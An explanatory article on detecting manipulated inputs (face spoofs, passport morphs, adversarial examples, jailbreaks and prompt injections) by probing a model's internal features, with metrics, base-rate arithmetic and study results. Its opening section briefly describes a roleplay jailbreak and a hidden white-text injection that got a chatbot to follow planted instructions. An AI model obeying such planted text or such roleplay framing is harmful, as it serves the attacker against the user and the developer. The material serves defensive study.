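# Can inspecting a model's internal representations catch manipulated inputs that fool output-level checks?

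## What is being inspected, and what is it compared with?

A manipulated input is data, such as an image or text, that someone has built to make an AI system give an output its operator does not want. Examples include a printed photograph that unlocks someone else's phone and a message that gets a chatbot to give advice its developer trained it to withhold. An output-level check looks for manipulation in the system's answer or decision, while a feature-level detector looks for it in the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Face recognition researchers have tested many feature-level detectors, and Google now runs some on Gemini, its main family of language models.

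### Five kinds of manipulated input

A spoof, or presentation attack, is a fake shown to a biometric sensor, such as a printed photo, a video replayed on a screen, or a mask. It can be very cheap. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and that a flat printed photo fooled the face unlock on 133 of them. In biometrics, a genuine, unmanipulated sample is called "bona fide".

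A morph is one face image blended from two people so that both can match it. In 2018 a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin with a picture that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She got the passport, according to VICE's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that a morph works at a border because the guard sees a resemblance and the face recognition software computes a high enough similarity, whichever of the two people turns up.

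In both cases the face matcher is working as intended. It measures whether two pictures look like the same person, and a photo of the phone's owner does look like the owner.

An adversarial example is different because it makes the system fail at its own task. Someone uses optimisation to change an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photo of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly and added a computed pattern too faint for people to see. The classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

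The remaining two kinds concern language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse. In a much-repeated case from 2023, users obtained instructions for making an incendiary by asking a chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to recite them as bedtime stories. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it from its user's task. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan added a line to his home page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing's chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output. In 2023 a version of GPT-4 with web access included the word in a short biography of him. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. The planted text can also be harmless in itself, as Narayanan's was.

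### From a face to an embedding, from a prompt to hidden states

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested 24 pretrained image networks as sources of features for catching spoofs. One of them, InternViT-6B, is a convenient example and has about 5.5 billion weights.

Software finds and crops the face in a video frame, then scales the crop to 448 by 448 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 602,112 numbers. The network divides the picture into 1,024 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a list of 3,200 numbers. It adds one extra vector to collect information from the whole picture. Then 45 successive layers each update all 1,025 vectors, mixing in information from the other positions. These intermediate vectors are the activations, or hidden states, and they total about 148 million numbers for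 a single face. After the last layer, Lorenz and colleagues keep only the extra vector, which is the embedding, a summary of the whole image in 3,200 numbers.

Developers train face recognition networks so that two photos of the same person get embeddings that lie close together, and the match score measures how close they are. InternViT, by contrast, is the image half of InternVL, a multimodal language model (one that takes pictures as well as text). A small connecting network passes InternViT's vectors to the language half, which writes an answer.

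A language model processes a prompt in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that the layers then update. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. It generates refusals the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, so they collected the hidden states at one layer near the middle of the model.

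A prompt of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 vectors, where the face yielded one, and a detector has to reduce them to a single score. The simple method is to average, but a few harmful lines in a very long document then barely affect the result. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built detectors that use the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring short stretch of text.

### The linear probe

Most of the feature-level detectors in this field are linear probes or close relatives of them. The formula is

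p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the embedding or the averaged hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. Let z be the sum of each number in h times its weight, plus b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a score p between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5, z = 2 gives about 0.88, and z = −3 gives about 0.05. The decision depends on whether p is above or below a threshold.

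Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, with y = 1 for one class and y = 0 for the other. The pretrained network computes h for each example, and an optimiser adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This quantity is near zero when p is close to the right label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong one. The pretrained network's weights never change, so it is called a "frozen encoder". A high p means different things in different papers. Lorenz and colleagues label bona fide faces 1, so a high p indicates a genuine face, while Kramár and colleagues label attacks 1, so a high p indicates an attack.

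The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure it without changing it. A probe shows whether a weighted sum of the activations at a given point can pick out information about some property, but not whether the network uses that information to produce its output.

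A probe on InternViT-6B has 3,201 trained parameters, while the model's own 5.5 billion stay fixed. The probe is deliberately small because a classifier this simple can learn little on its own. If it separates attacks from bona fide faces, the model's features must already nearly separate them.

Even a small probe can overfit if the training set is also small. MSU-MFSD, one of the four spoof datasets that Lorenz and colleagues use, has 3,196 training frames. A linear rule with 3,201 free parameters can fit practically any labelling of 3,196 points, including random labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that such overfitting makes a probe's readings meaningless. The evidence therefore has to come from images outside the training set, not from a good score on the training images. A transfer test is harder because it uses data from a source, camera or attack method that was absent from training.

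### Four rivals

"Features beat outputs" can mean at least four things, because there are four different opponents.

The weakest baseline is the system's own decision. For a face system, this is the match score. Detecting spoofs better than the match score does is unimpressive, because nobody designed the score to tell skin from paper. A language model's refusal is a fairer baseline, because developers train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

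Another method is to ask a model directly whether an image is an attack. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, showed 16 openly available multimodal models one face image at a time and instructed them to return a single number between 0 (definitely an attack) and 1 (definitely bona fide). This requires no training or labelled attacks, and anyone who can send the model an image can do it.

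Before a model writes "yes" or "no", however, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the written answer doesn't show whether "yes" scored slightly or much higher than "no". Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues therefore also asked for a yes or a no, collected the scores of 40 tokens (15 variants of "yes" and 25 of "no", differing in capitalization and punctuation), and trained a small neural network on those scores.

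This classifier on output probabilities is the most informative baseline for judging whether access to a model's internals helps. A probe has both that access and a training set of labelled attacks, while direct questioning has neither. The classifier also has the labelled attacks, so the gap between it and the probe comes closer to showing what internal access adds. The control is imperfect because the classifier uses only 40 numbers, compared with the probe's 3,200, and the wording of the question affects those 40.

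Another comparison is with a separate classifier, a different model that judges the same input or the system's response. For faces, Lorenz and colleagues include DeepPixBiS, a compact network whose roughly 3 million weights are all trained to detect spoofs. For text, Kramár and colleagues give a second language model the user's prompt and instructions for judging it. Such classifiers also have hidden layers, but they count as alternatives to internal inspection because their features are not those of the system under attack.

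For someone deciding what to install, the most important comparison is between a probe and a separate classifier. Kramár and colleagues point out that a classifier as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of every request, whereas a probe uses activations that the model has already computed while processing the prompt. A probe that only matched the classifier's performance would therefore still be much cheaper for the same result.

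The biometric work blurs this distinction because Lorenz and colleagues probe general-purpose image encoders rather than the face matcher that the printed photo fools. Such a probe is a feature-level detector by construction, but in a working system it would run alongside the matcher, much as a separate image classifier would. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, read the hidden states of the same model that receives the malicious prompt. Some researchers also fine-tune the encoder, adjusting its weights for the detection task, so the result no longer describes what the original features contained.

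Whether inspecting internal representations catches what output-level checks miss depends on what it is compared with. On the same images, it could well outperform a match score, outperform output probabilities by a smaller margin, and fail to outperform a good separate classifier.

### Counting the errors

A detector can fail by accepting an attack or by rejecting a bona fide sample. The international standard for testing spoof detectors, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a rate for each failure. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly accepts as bona fide. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide presentations that it wrongly flags as attacks. Outside biometrics, these are usually called the miss rate and the false-alarm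 rate. The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a photo held up to a camera, but Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues calculate error rates for morphs in a similar way.

ISO/IEC defines APCER for one type of attack at a time, and illustrates why with two systems facing ten types of fake. One detects nine types every time and the tenth never, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of every type. The first system has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets in every time. Research papers still often pool all attacks into one figure. ISO/IEC also cautions that error rates measured on one set of fakes may not hold for another, and that different testers may get different rates with the same type of fake.

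ACER, the average classification error rate, is the mean of the two: (APCER + BPCER)/2. It is the main metric in most of the face studies, although it is not among the metrics the standard defines. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses by coin flip has an ACER of 50%. So does one that accepts everything, since its APCER is 100% and its BPCER is 0%. An ACER of 5% can mean 5% of each error, or 10% of attacks accepted and no false alarms, so detectors with the same ACER can behave very differently.

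All of these rates depend on the threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. Lorenz and colleagues find that threshold on a development set, which is a set of images held apart for tuning, and apply it unchanged to the test images. The two errors may no longer balance on images from a new camera, and the ACER reflects any imbalance.

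AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of bona fide inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen bona fide input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

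AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is. If a detector scores 5% of bona fide inputs as more suspicious than every attack and the rest as less suspicious than every attack, its AUROC is 0.95. But at any false-alarm rate under 5% it catches no attacks, because the threshold is then above every attack's score.

For that reason, people who run a detector tend to fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST said that a leading algorithm, which compares a suspect passport photo with a trusted live one, catches roughly 72% of morphs at one false alarm per hundred genuine photos.

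### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and its detector misses 5% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate inputs. The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, so only about 0.2% of its 50,090 alarms are real.

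Now cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and leave the miss rate alone. The false alarms fall to about 1,000, and 95 real alarms out of roughly 1,095 make about 9%. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95, with false alarms still at 5%, would have left the figure at 0.2%. In general, if a fraction π of inputs are attacks, the detector catches a share r of them and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

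πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 bona fide inputs.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Ngan and Grother say the prevalence of morphs is unknown and hard to quantify without detection tools. European border inspectors have found more than 1,000 passports with morphed photos, according to Science Norway. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in which about half had never discovered a morph and the rest had found between one and five. Ngan and Grother advise a passport office that thinks morphs are rare to set the threshold so that staff can investigate each day's false alarms, and to accept that some morphs will get past. Kramár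 and colleagues, working with Gemini, likewise give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests when they choose a threshold.

Research datasets, by contrast, contain more attacks than bona fide images. The test portion of OULU-NPU, a spoof dataset used throughout the face studies, has 9,600 attack images and 2,400 bona fide ones. FRLL, which Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues use for morphs, has 5,700 morphs and 204 bona fide photos. A single false alarm on FRLL is a rate of about 0.5%, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector reaches a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

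## Why might internal features hold evidence that the output has lost?

A neural network computes its output in steps, and each step can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The argument for inspecting internal features starts from this fact and is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to.

### The order of computation

Let Y stand for whether an input is manipulated, X for the input, H for the complete hidden state at some layer, and O for the output. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If half of all inputs are manipulated, that uncertainty is one bit, so perfect evidence is worth one bit and useless evidence zero. The network computes H from X, and O from H, so

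I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;H) ≥ I(Y;O)

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states for any function of the data. Anyone who holds H can run the remaining layers, obtain O and apply whatever rule works on O. The best possible detector on H therefore makes no more errors than the best possible detector on O and, by the same reasoning, no fewer than the best possible detector on X. Language models often sample their words from the computed probabilities, but that randomness does not depend on Y, so the order stays the same.

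If a phone unlocks for both its owner and a printed photo of the owner, it gives the same output in both cases. That output contains no evidence of the attack, even if the grain of the paper is visible in the camera's image.

The inequality allows information to be lost at any step, but for text, almost none is lost on the way to the hidden state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden vectors at the last token. Their proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that random initialisation misses it with probability one. A single example with a nonzero distance rules out the first case,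 and they showed that training doesn't move the weights into the thin set. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Exceptions are possible, for instance when someone rounds the numbers coarsely to save memory.

So I(Y;X) and I(Y;H) are practically equal for a prompt. The full list of next-token probabilities usually preserves the evidence too, because the model computes it from a much shorter vector using a fixed linear map that someone with the weights can ordinarily undo. Most of the loss happens when the system reduces that list to one chosen word or a refusal.

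### Two faces and their midpoint

We can calculate what the output loses when the input is a morph. Many face recognition networks scale every embedding to length 1 and use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as the match score. Suppose a system accepts any pair with a cosine above 0.4. If Anna's embedding a and Berta's embedding b have a cosine of 0.1, the system does not mistake Anna for Berta.

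Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, worked out which embedding would be hardest for such a matcher, meaning the one whose lower score against the two people is as high as possible. It is the normalised midpoint

m = (a + b) / |a + b|

and it lies at half the angle from each person. Here |a + b|² = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, so |a + b| ≈ 1.483. The cosine between m and a is then (1 + 0.1)/1.483 ≈ 0.74, and the cosine with b is the same. Both women match comfortably. In general, two people whose embeddings have cosine s each score √((1 + s)/2) against their midpoint, which is still 0.71 when s is zero.

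Anna stands at a border gate with a passport whose photo has embedding m, and the score is 0.74. The next traveller's passport is genuine but nine years old, and her score is also 0.74 because she has aged and the lighting is poor. No threshold on the score can separate these two cases. The vectors from the live photo to the passport photo also have the same length, about 0.72.

The two difference vectors may still point in different directions. For Anna, m − a ≈ 0.67b − 0.33a, which has a cosine of about 0.89 with Berta's embedding, so it points largely towards Berta. The second traveller's difference vector reflects age and lighting. The gate has no information about who Berta is, so a detector would have to learn from examples what ordinary change in one person looks like. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues trained detectors on such difference vectors in *Deep Face Representations for Differential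 Morphing Attack Detection* (2020), after finding that the distance alone could not separate morphs from bona fide photos.

Real morphs only approximate the midpoint. In Scherhag and colleagues' tests, the face recognition system ArcFace accepted 50% to 93% of equal blends, depending on the morphing tool and the photo collection. When the attacker contributed only a quarter of the blend, which moves it towards the accomplice, ArcFace accepted 2% to 17%.

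The geometry also allows genuine pairs and morphs to score in separate ranges. If a matcher scored nearly every genuine pair above 0.8, a threshold of 0.78 would stop even the perfect midpoint in this example. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) compared a 2017 and a 2019 matcher on morphs made by a generative network. At thresholds where each matcher wrongly rejected 0.73% of genuine pairs, the older one accepted 1.99% of the morphs and the newer one 0.07%. When the thresholds were set for equal false acceptances instead, the newer one accepted more morphs, 2.96%. The protection came from a stricter threshold, which the better matcher could use without wrongly rejecting more genuine pairs. The morphs also seem to have been weak, since neither matcher accepted many of them.

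### Evidence in the features, absence in the answer

Studies of multimodal language models provide more direct evidence that a model's answer can omit information in its internal features. These studies used ordinary questions about images, not attacks.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied errors such as a model answering "green" about a red traffic light. They trained probes to detect whether the model's hidden states supported the correct answer. They estimated that this evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because probes can produce false positives and false negatives, they also tested them on images edited to make the relevant object more or less visible, and used the results to calculate bounds on these percentages. The lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%.

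Those are large shares, but the probe used human annotations to locate the object and selected from a fixed set of colours, materials or shapes. "Encoded" here means readable by someone who knows where to look and what to look for. An attack detector has a similar advantage, because it learns what to look for from its training labels.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about. On 83 items where the blur barely changed one model's output, linear probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to get a "gap" of at least 0.65. This exaggerates the contrast because a probe that guesses scores 50%, while an answer that never changes scores zero. Selecting items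 where one model's output barely changed also builds in some of the result. Still, 72% is well above chance, and the answers reveal little of the difference between blurred and clean images.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that probes could read the correct answer from intermediate layers, but these layers had little effect on the output. To change the answer, the researchers had to intervene on the late layers.

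### Easier to read

Internal features are computed from the raw input, so they can't hold more information than it does about whether the input was manipulated: I(Y;X) is at least as large as I(Y;H). An ideal classifier on the pixels or the prompt would therefore do at least as well as any probe, and any advantage a probe has over a separate input classifier must be practical.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the practical side with an encrypted message. Given unlimited computation, the ciphertext contains everything the plain text does, but almost any reader will do better with the plain text. They define usable information relative to a family of predictors V, such as all linear rules:

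I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family V can reach without the input, H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach with the input, and usable information is the difference between them. Suppose half the images are attacks, so that no rule can get below 1 bit per image without the input. If the best linear rule reaches 0.95 bits on raw pixels and 0.30 bits on an embedding, then the pixels hold 0.05 bits of linearly usable information and the embedding holds 0.70, even though the encoder computed the embedding from those same pixels. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information.

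If V expands to include large neural networks, the pixels provide at least as much usable information as a linear rule gets from the features, since V then contains the encoder followed by that rule. But finding that network within V takes data. In Xu and colleagues' bound, the error in estimating usable information from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the complexity of the family. A linear probe can therefore work with fewer labelled attacks than a network that has to learn its features from scratch, and it also takes less compute where it can reuse the system's own activations.

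### One vector is not the hidden state

The inequality compares the output with the complete hidden state, which most face probes don't receive. Each of the 30 probes that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained reads a single vector h per image, either a summary vector or an average over the image's patches. The language half of a multimodal model receives many more vectors. In *InternVL3.5* (2025), for example, the encoder produces 1,024 patch vectors, and the model compresses them into 256 before passing them on. Both h and the answer O are functions of H, but neither is a function of the other, so the inequality does not rank them. A cue confined to one patch, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, can be lost in the average while the language half still detects it.

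Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues fine-tuned the language half of InternVL3-8B on labelled faces and left its vision encoder frozen. When asked for a score in words, the models had average error rates (ACER) of 16.3% on spoofs and 2.9% on morphs. The best probes on any frozen encoder had 24.4% and 5.0%. A probe on the small encoder InternViT-300M had 41.8% and 28.3%, and InternVL3-8B probably uses that encoder, as the 8B model of the next version does. If so, the frozen features contained far more evidence than a linear probe could extract from one vector. However, the fine-tuned models also learned from 87,636 general questions and answers about faces, so the gap isn't due only to how much of the features each method could use.

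A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares each probe with 1,000 copies trained on shuffled answers. If the probe scores no better than the copies, the paper treats this as a limit of probes on averaged features, not as proof that the information is missing. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) similarly cautions that a drop in probe accuracy from one layer to the next does not measure how much information the network lost.

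### What training for recognition discards

Sometimes the evidence does disappear. Kelly and colleagues' matcher reduces 37,632 pixel values to an embedding of 128 numbers, and many different images have nearly the same embedding. Training for recognition rewards this, because expression, background and paper texture should not affect the match. Scherhag and colleagues report that printing and rescanning passport photos barely affects recognition, so any trace the paper leaves in the embedding has little influence on the match.

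Wandzik, Kaeding and Vicente Garcia (2018), in *Morphing Detection Using a General-Purpose Face Recognition System*, tested the effect on morphs by training linear classifiers on features from three recognition networks and from LBP, a hand-designed description of local image texture.

| Source of features | Recognition accuracy | Morph detection accuracy, final features | Morph detection accuracy, earlier layer |
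|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| DLib | 99.1% | 77.2% | 87.3% |
| VGG-Face | 97.3% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| LBP | 95.2% | 99.2% | not applicable |

The texture features were the worst at recognising people but the best at spotting morphs, and all three networks spotted morphs better from an earlier layer than from their final one. The texture features' lead is larger than the variation between test rounds, but the differences among the networks' final features are not. The earlier layers supplied tens of thousands of numbers, compared with 128 to 4,096 for the final ones, which may explain some of their advantage. A single procedure made all the morphs, so the texture features may have picked up blending marks specific to that procedure.

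Later layers make the properties that training rewards easier to extract, but they may discard other information. Whether they keep evidence that an input was manipulated depends on what the network learned to do.

### The attacked network or another one

A detector can read the features of the attacked system or those of another network, but the inequality applies only to the attacked system's features. A manipulation that changes that system's output must also change its hidden state, but it need not change another network's features. Even in the attacked system, the changed hidden state may not look manipulated. By the last layer, the activations for the manipulated panda image may resemble those for an ordinary gibbon image, which is why distance-based detectors also compare activations at earlier layers with those of normal inputs.

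Impersonation is hard to detect from the attacked network's final embedding, because a printed photo succeeds by having an embedding close to the owner's. InternViT was not trained to discard everything except identity, so its features for a print and a live face need not be similar.

Another network can also resist an attack because the attacker designed the input around different weights. For 506 pairs of people, Kelly and colleagues generated images whose embeddings in one matcher, MobileFaceNet, lay close to the midpoint between the two people's embeddings. MobileFaceNet accepted all of these images as both people. Two matchers that weren't used to make the images, VGG16 and ArcFace, accepted 33.6% and 47.9% of them, so the protection was only partial. Those two matchers accepted more of the ordinary blended photos, which weren't tailored to any network, at 63.0% and 85.4%.

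A different network can detect the evidence at least as well as the model's own encoder. In Zhang's experiment, a separate CLIP encoder detected the blur with 82% accuracy, slightly better than any of the six models' own encoders.

With text, the attacked model's own features can hold evidence that a separate network can't extract from the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request in a code that a large model can decipher and a small classifier can't. The raw text contains the request, as Xu and colleagues' ciphertext contains the plain text, but the small classifier can't use it. If the large model deciphers the request in order to answer it, a linear probe may be able to read the result from the model's hidden states.

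## Can face recognition features expose a morphed passport photo?

In many countries, passport applicants supply their own photo, as a file or on paper. Scherhag and colleagues describe how a morph exploits this. Someone who can't travel under their own name, such as a wanted criminal, finds a similar-looking accomplice and blends their two faces into one picture. The accomplice applies with that picture and truthful personal details, and the criminal travels on the real passport that the office issues. Ngan and Grother call this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Checks for forgery don't help because nobody has forged the passport. Slides from NIST cite a Slovenian airport police officer who reported in late 2022 that the country had detected more than 40 morphing cases since 2020.

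At the border, the face matcher accepts the second traveller because the morph's embedding is close to both people's. Scherhag and colleagues set their matchers to accept one in a thousand ordinary impostors, as the EU border agency recommends. At that setting, a commercial matcher accepted 60% to 97% of morphs that blended both faces equally, even more than ArcFace did in the same tests. Neither matcher rejected any genuine travellers.

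Biometric Update reports that Mei Ngan of NIST compared algorithms from five leading developers over seven years. The algorithms now wrongly reject far fewer genuine faces, but their vulnerability to morphs has improved little, if at all.

A separate detector can work in two settings. A passport office handling a first application has only the submitted photo, so it needs single-image detection. A border gate also has a live picture of the traveller, so it can use differential detection, which compares the two images.

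### From the document photo alone

Averaging two faces smooths the skin and can leave double edges where hair, pupils or nostrils don't line up. It also disturbs the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture. A single-image detector has to rely on traces like these, because nothing in a single photo indicates whose face it should show.

Wandzik and colleagues' comparison with simple texture measurements showed that face recognition embeddings are a poor source of such traces. More recent work uses general-purpose image networks instead. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection*, Colbois and Marcel (2024) froze five networks trained without morphs and trained a linear support vector machine on each network's features. Like the linear probe, this classifier computes a weighted sum, but it is trained to find the weights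 that leave the widest gap between the two classes.

Colbois and Marcel made morphs with five algorithms from three families. Landmark methods align the facial features of two photos and average the pixels. The other two families synthesise a new face with an image generator, either a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a more recent diffusion model. For comparison, they trained all the weights of a compact network, MixFaceNet, directly on the images.

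The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates, in percent, across the morph families tested.

| Network | What its pretraining taught it | All families in training | One family in training, others in the test | Digital training images, printed and scanned test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 0.4–1.7 | 0.9–8.3 | 4.0–15.0 |
| AIM | Predict the next patch of an image | 0.1–0.2 | 11.2–27.9 | 4.8–32.5 |
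| DINOv2 | Represent images without labels | 2.5–5.5 | 8.3–20.8 | 5.6–8.9 |
| DNADet | Recognise blurring, compression and other degradation | 5.7–6.1 | 16.2–41.5 | 16.2–60.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Classify everyday objects | 6.4–9.7 | 17.7–36.6 | 20.6–35.2 |
| MixFaceNet | None (trained on the morphs) | 5.3–7.1 | 18.1–34.6 | 22.1–50.2 |

The first two columns of results come from FFHQ, a varied collection of faces from Flickr. When the training data includes every morph family, AIM's features separate morphs from bona fide photos almost perfectly. When it includes only one, the same features give error rates of 11% to 28% on the others. The linear rule evidently learned marks of particular morphing methods that don't carry over well to others. CLIP's features held up best, beating MixFaceNet in all of these held-out tests.

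That advantage over an ordinary image classifier doesn't always hold. Colbois and Marcel trained detectors only on diffusion morphs and tested them on landmark morphs, using FRGC, a collection of uniform, passport-style photos. MixFaceNet had an error rate of 1.0%, compared with 4.3% for CLIP and 33.8% for AIM.

The variety of the training photos mattered too. AIM's detector made no errors on a third collection, FRLL, after training on FFHQ, but its error rates on the same images ranged from 1.5% to 23.5% after training on FRGC.

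The last column matters to any passport office that accepts paper photos. It uses FRGC, on which every detector was nearly perfect when the images were digital. Printing and scanning a photo blurs the traces of blending and adds new traces. DNADet's features, which separate images by the kind of degradation they have undergone, did worse than chance on two of the three sets of scanned morphs. DINOv2's features did best. Colbois and Marcel printed and scanned the photos on only one office machine, so another machine could produce a different ranking.

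A detector trained only on bona fide photos would have no particular morphing tool to overfit to. Colbois and Marcel built one by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the bona fide features:

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

This describes the features h as a set of overlapping clouds, each with a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread Σₖ. The detector flags any photo whose features have a low probability under the mixture. With DNADet's features, this one-class detector had error rates under 1% for all three families on FRGC, but 27% to 33% on FFHQ. It seems to need genuine photos that closely resemble one another, which a strict passport photo standard might provide. It also relied on some attack data, since Colbois and Marcel chose the number of clouds by testing on validation sets that included morphs.

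Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer*, tried a vision transformer instead. In this kind of network, every patch of the picture can exchange information with every other patch, which might suit traces that are spread across a whole face. They took one trained to classify everyday images and fitted a linear support vector machine to its summary vector of 1,024 numbers. The data came from 140 people and five morphing algorithms. Three of the algorithms were GANs, so the researchers also ran genuine photos through a GAN to keep the classifier from flagging every GAN image.

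When the training and test morphs came from the same landmark algorithm, the equal error rate was 0.5%. It rose to 23.5% when the test morphs came from a second landmark algorithm, which retouches its output. A detector trained only on StyleGAN morphs had an error rate of 37.9% on those retouched morphs.

The transformer's error rate on digital images, averaged over the combinations of training and test algorithm, was 13.6%, the lowest of eight methods. The second-best method, which combines features from two older networks, had 14.8%. This difference deserves little weight because the appendix lists identical figures for the two methods, to two decimal places, in the five digital tests that used the retouched morphs for training, which looks like a copying error. When the training and test photos were both printed and scanned, the transformer's average rose to 18.3%, and six of the other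 seven methods had lower error rates. The best of them, at 7.6%, used hand-designed texture measurements from different regions of the face.

Average error rates also don't show how many genuine photos a detector must flag to catch nearly every morph, or how much its accuracy varies between morphing tools. *FD-MAD* (2026) lists results for several earlier detectors on public morph collections. A MixFaceNet detector had an average equal error rate of 13.7%, but it would have had to flag about 75% of genuine photos to miss no more than 1% of morphs. Con-Text Net A made no errors on morphs from one landmark-based tool, FaceMorph, but had an equal error rate of 26.2% on morphs from another, WebMorph.

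*XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) had more encouraging results after adapting CLIP by aligning faces with written descriptions of what morphing does to identity, geometry, texture and consistency. The paper reports an equal error rate of 2.92% on GAN morphs after training on SMDD. According to Colbois and Marcel, SMDD contains morphs from only one landmark method, so the model had not trained on GAN morphs. But the adaptation changes how CLIP computes its features, so the result doesn't show that the original features contained the evidence in an easily readable form.

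NIST has independently tested morph detectors since 2018, using images their developers haven't seen. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at one false alarm per hundred genuine photos. A University of Bologna detector was the exception, missing only 5% of morphs from a tool built on the university's own techniques. After NIST printed and scanned the same photos, that detector's miss rate rose by 49% (presumably percentage points). Most of the other detectors flagged nearly all the scanned photos as morphs, including the genuine ones.

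Five years later the best detectors were much better, but only on morphs made with software whose output they had seen in training. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of those morphs, with a 1% false alarm rate. On morphs from unfamiliar software, accuracy could fall to well below 40%. The attacker chooses the software, and the passport office usually doesn't know which software was used.

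### Comparing the photo with a live face

Given a live picture of the traveller, a detector can search the passport photo for a second person's identity instead of traces of image processing. Face recognition features are well suited to this. The 2020 detector by Scherhag and colleagues works in three steps.

A frozen face recognition network converts each picture into an embedding. With ArcFace, the passport photo becomes a vector r of 512 numbers, and the live picture becomes a vector p of the same length.

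Second, the detector subtracts one from the other, d = r − p, which keeps the direction of the difference as well as its length.

Third, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel classifies d. Its score is

f(d) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ|d − dᵢ|²)

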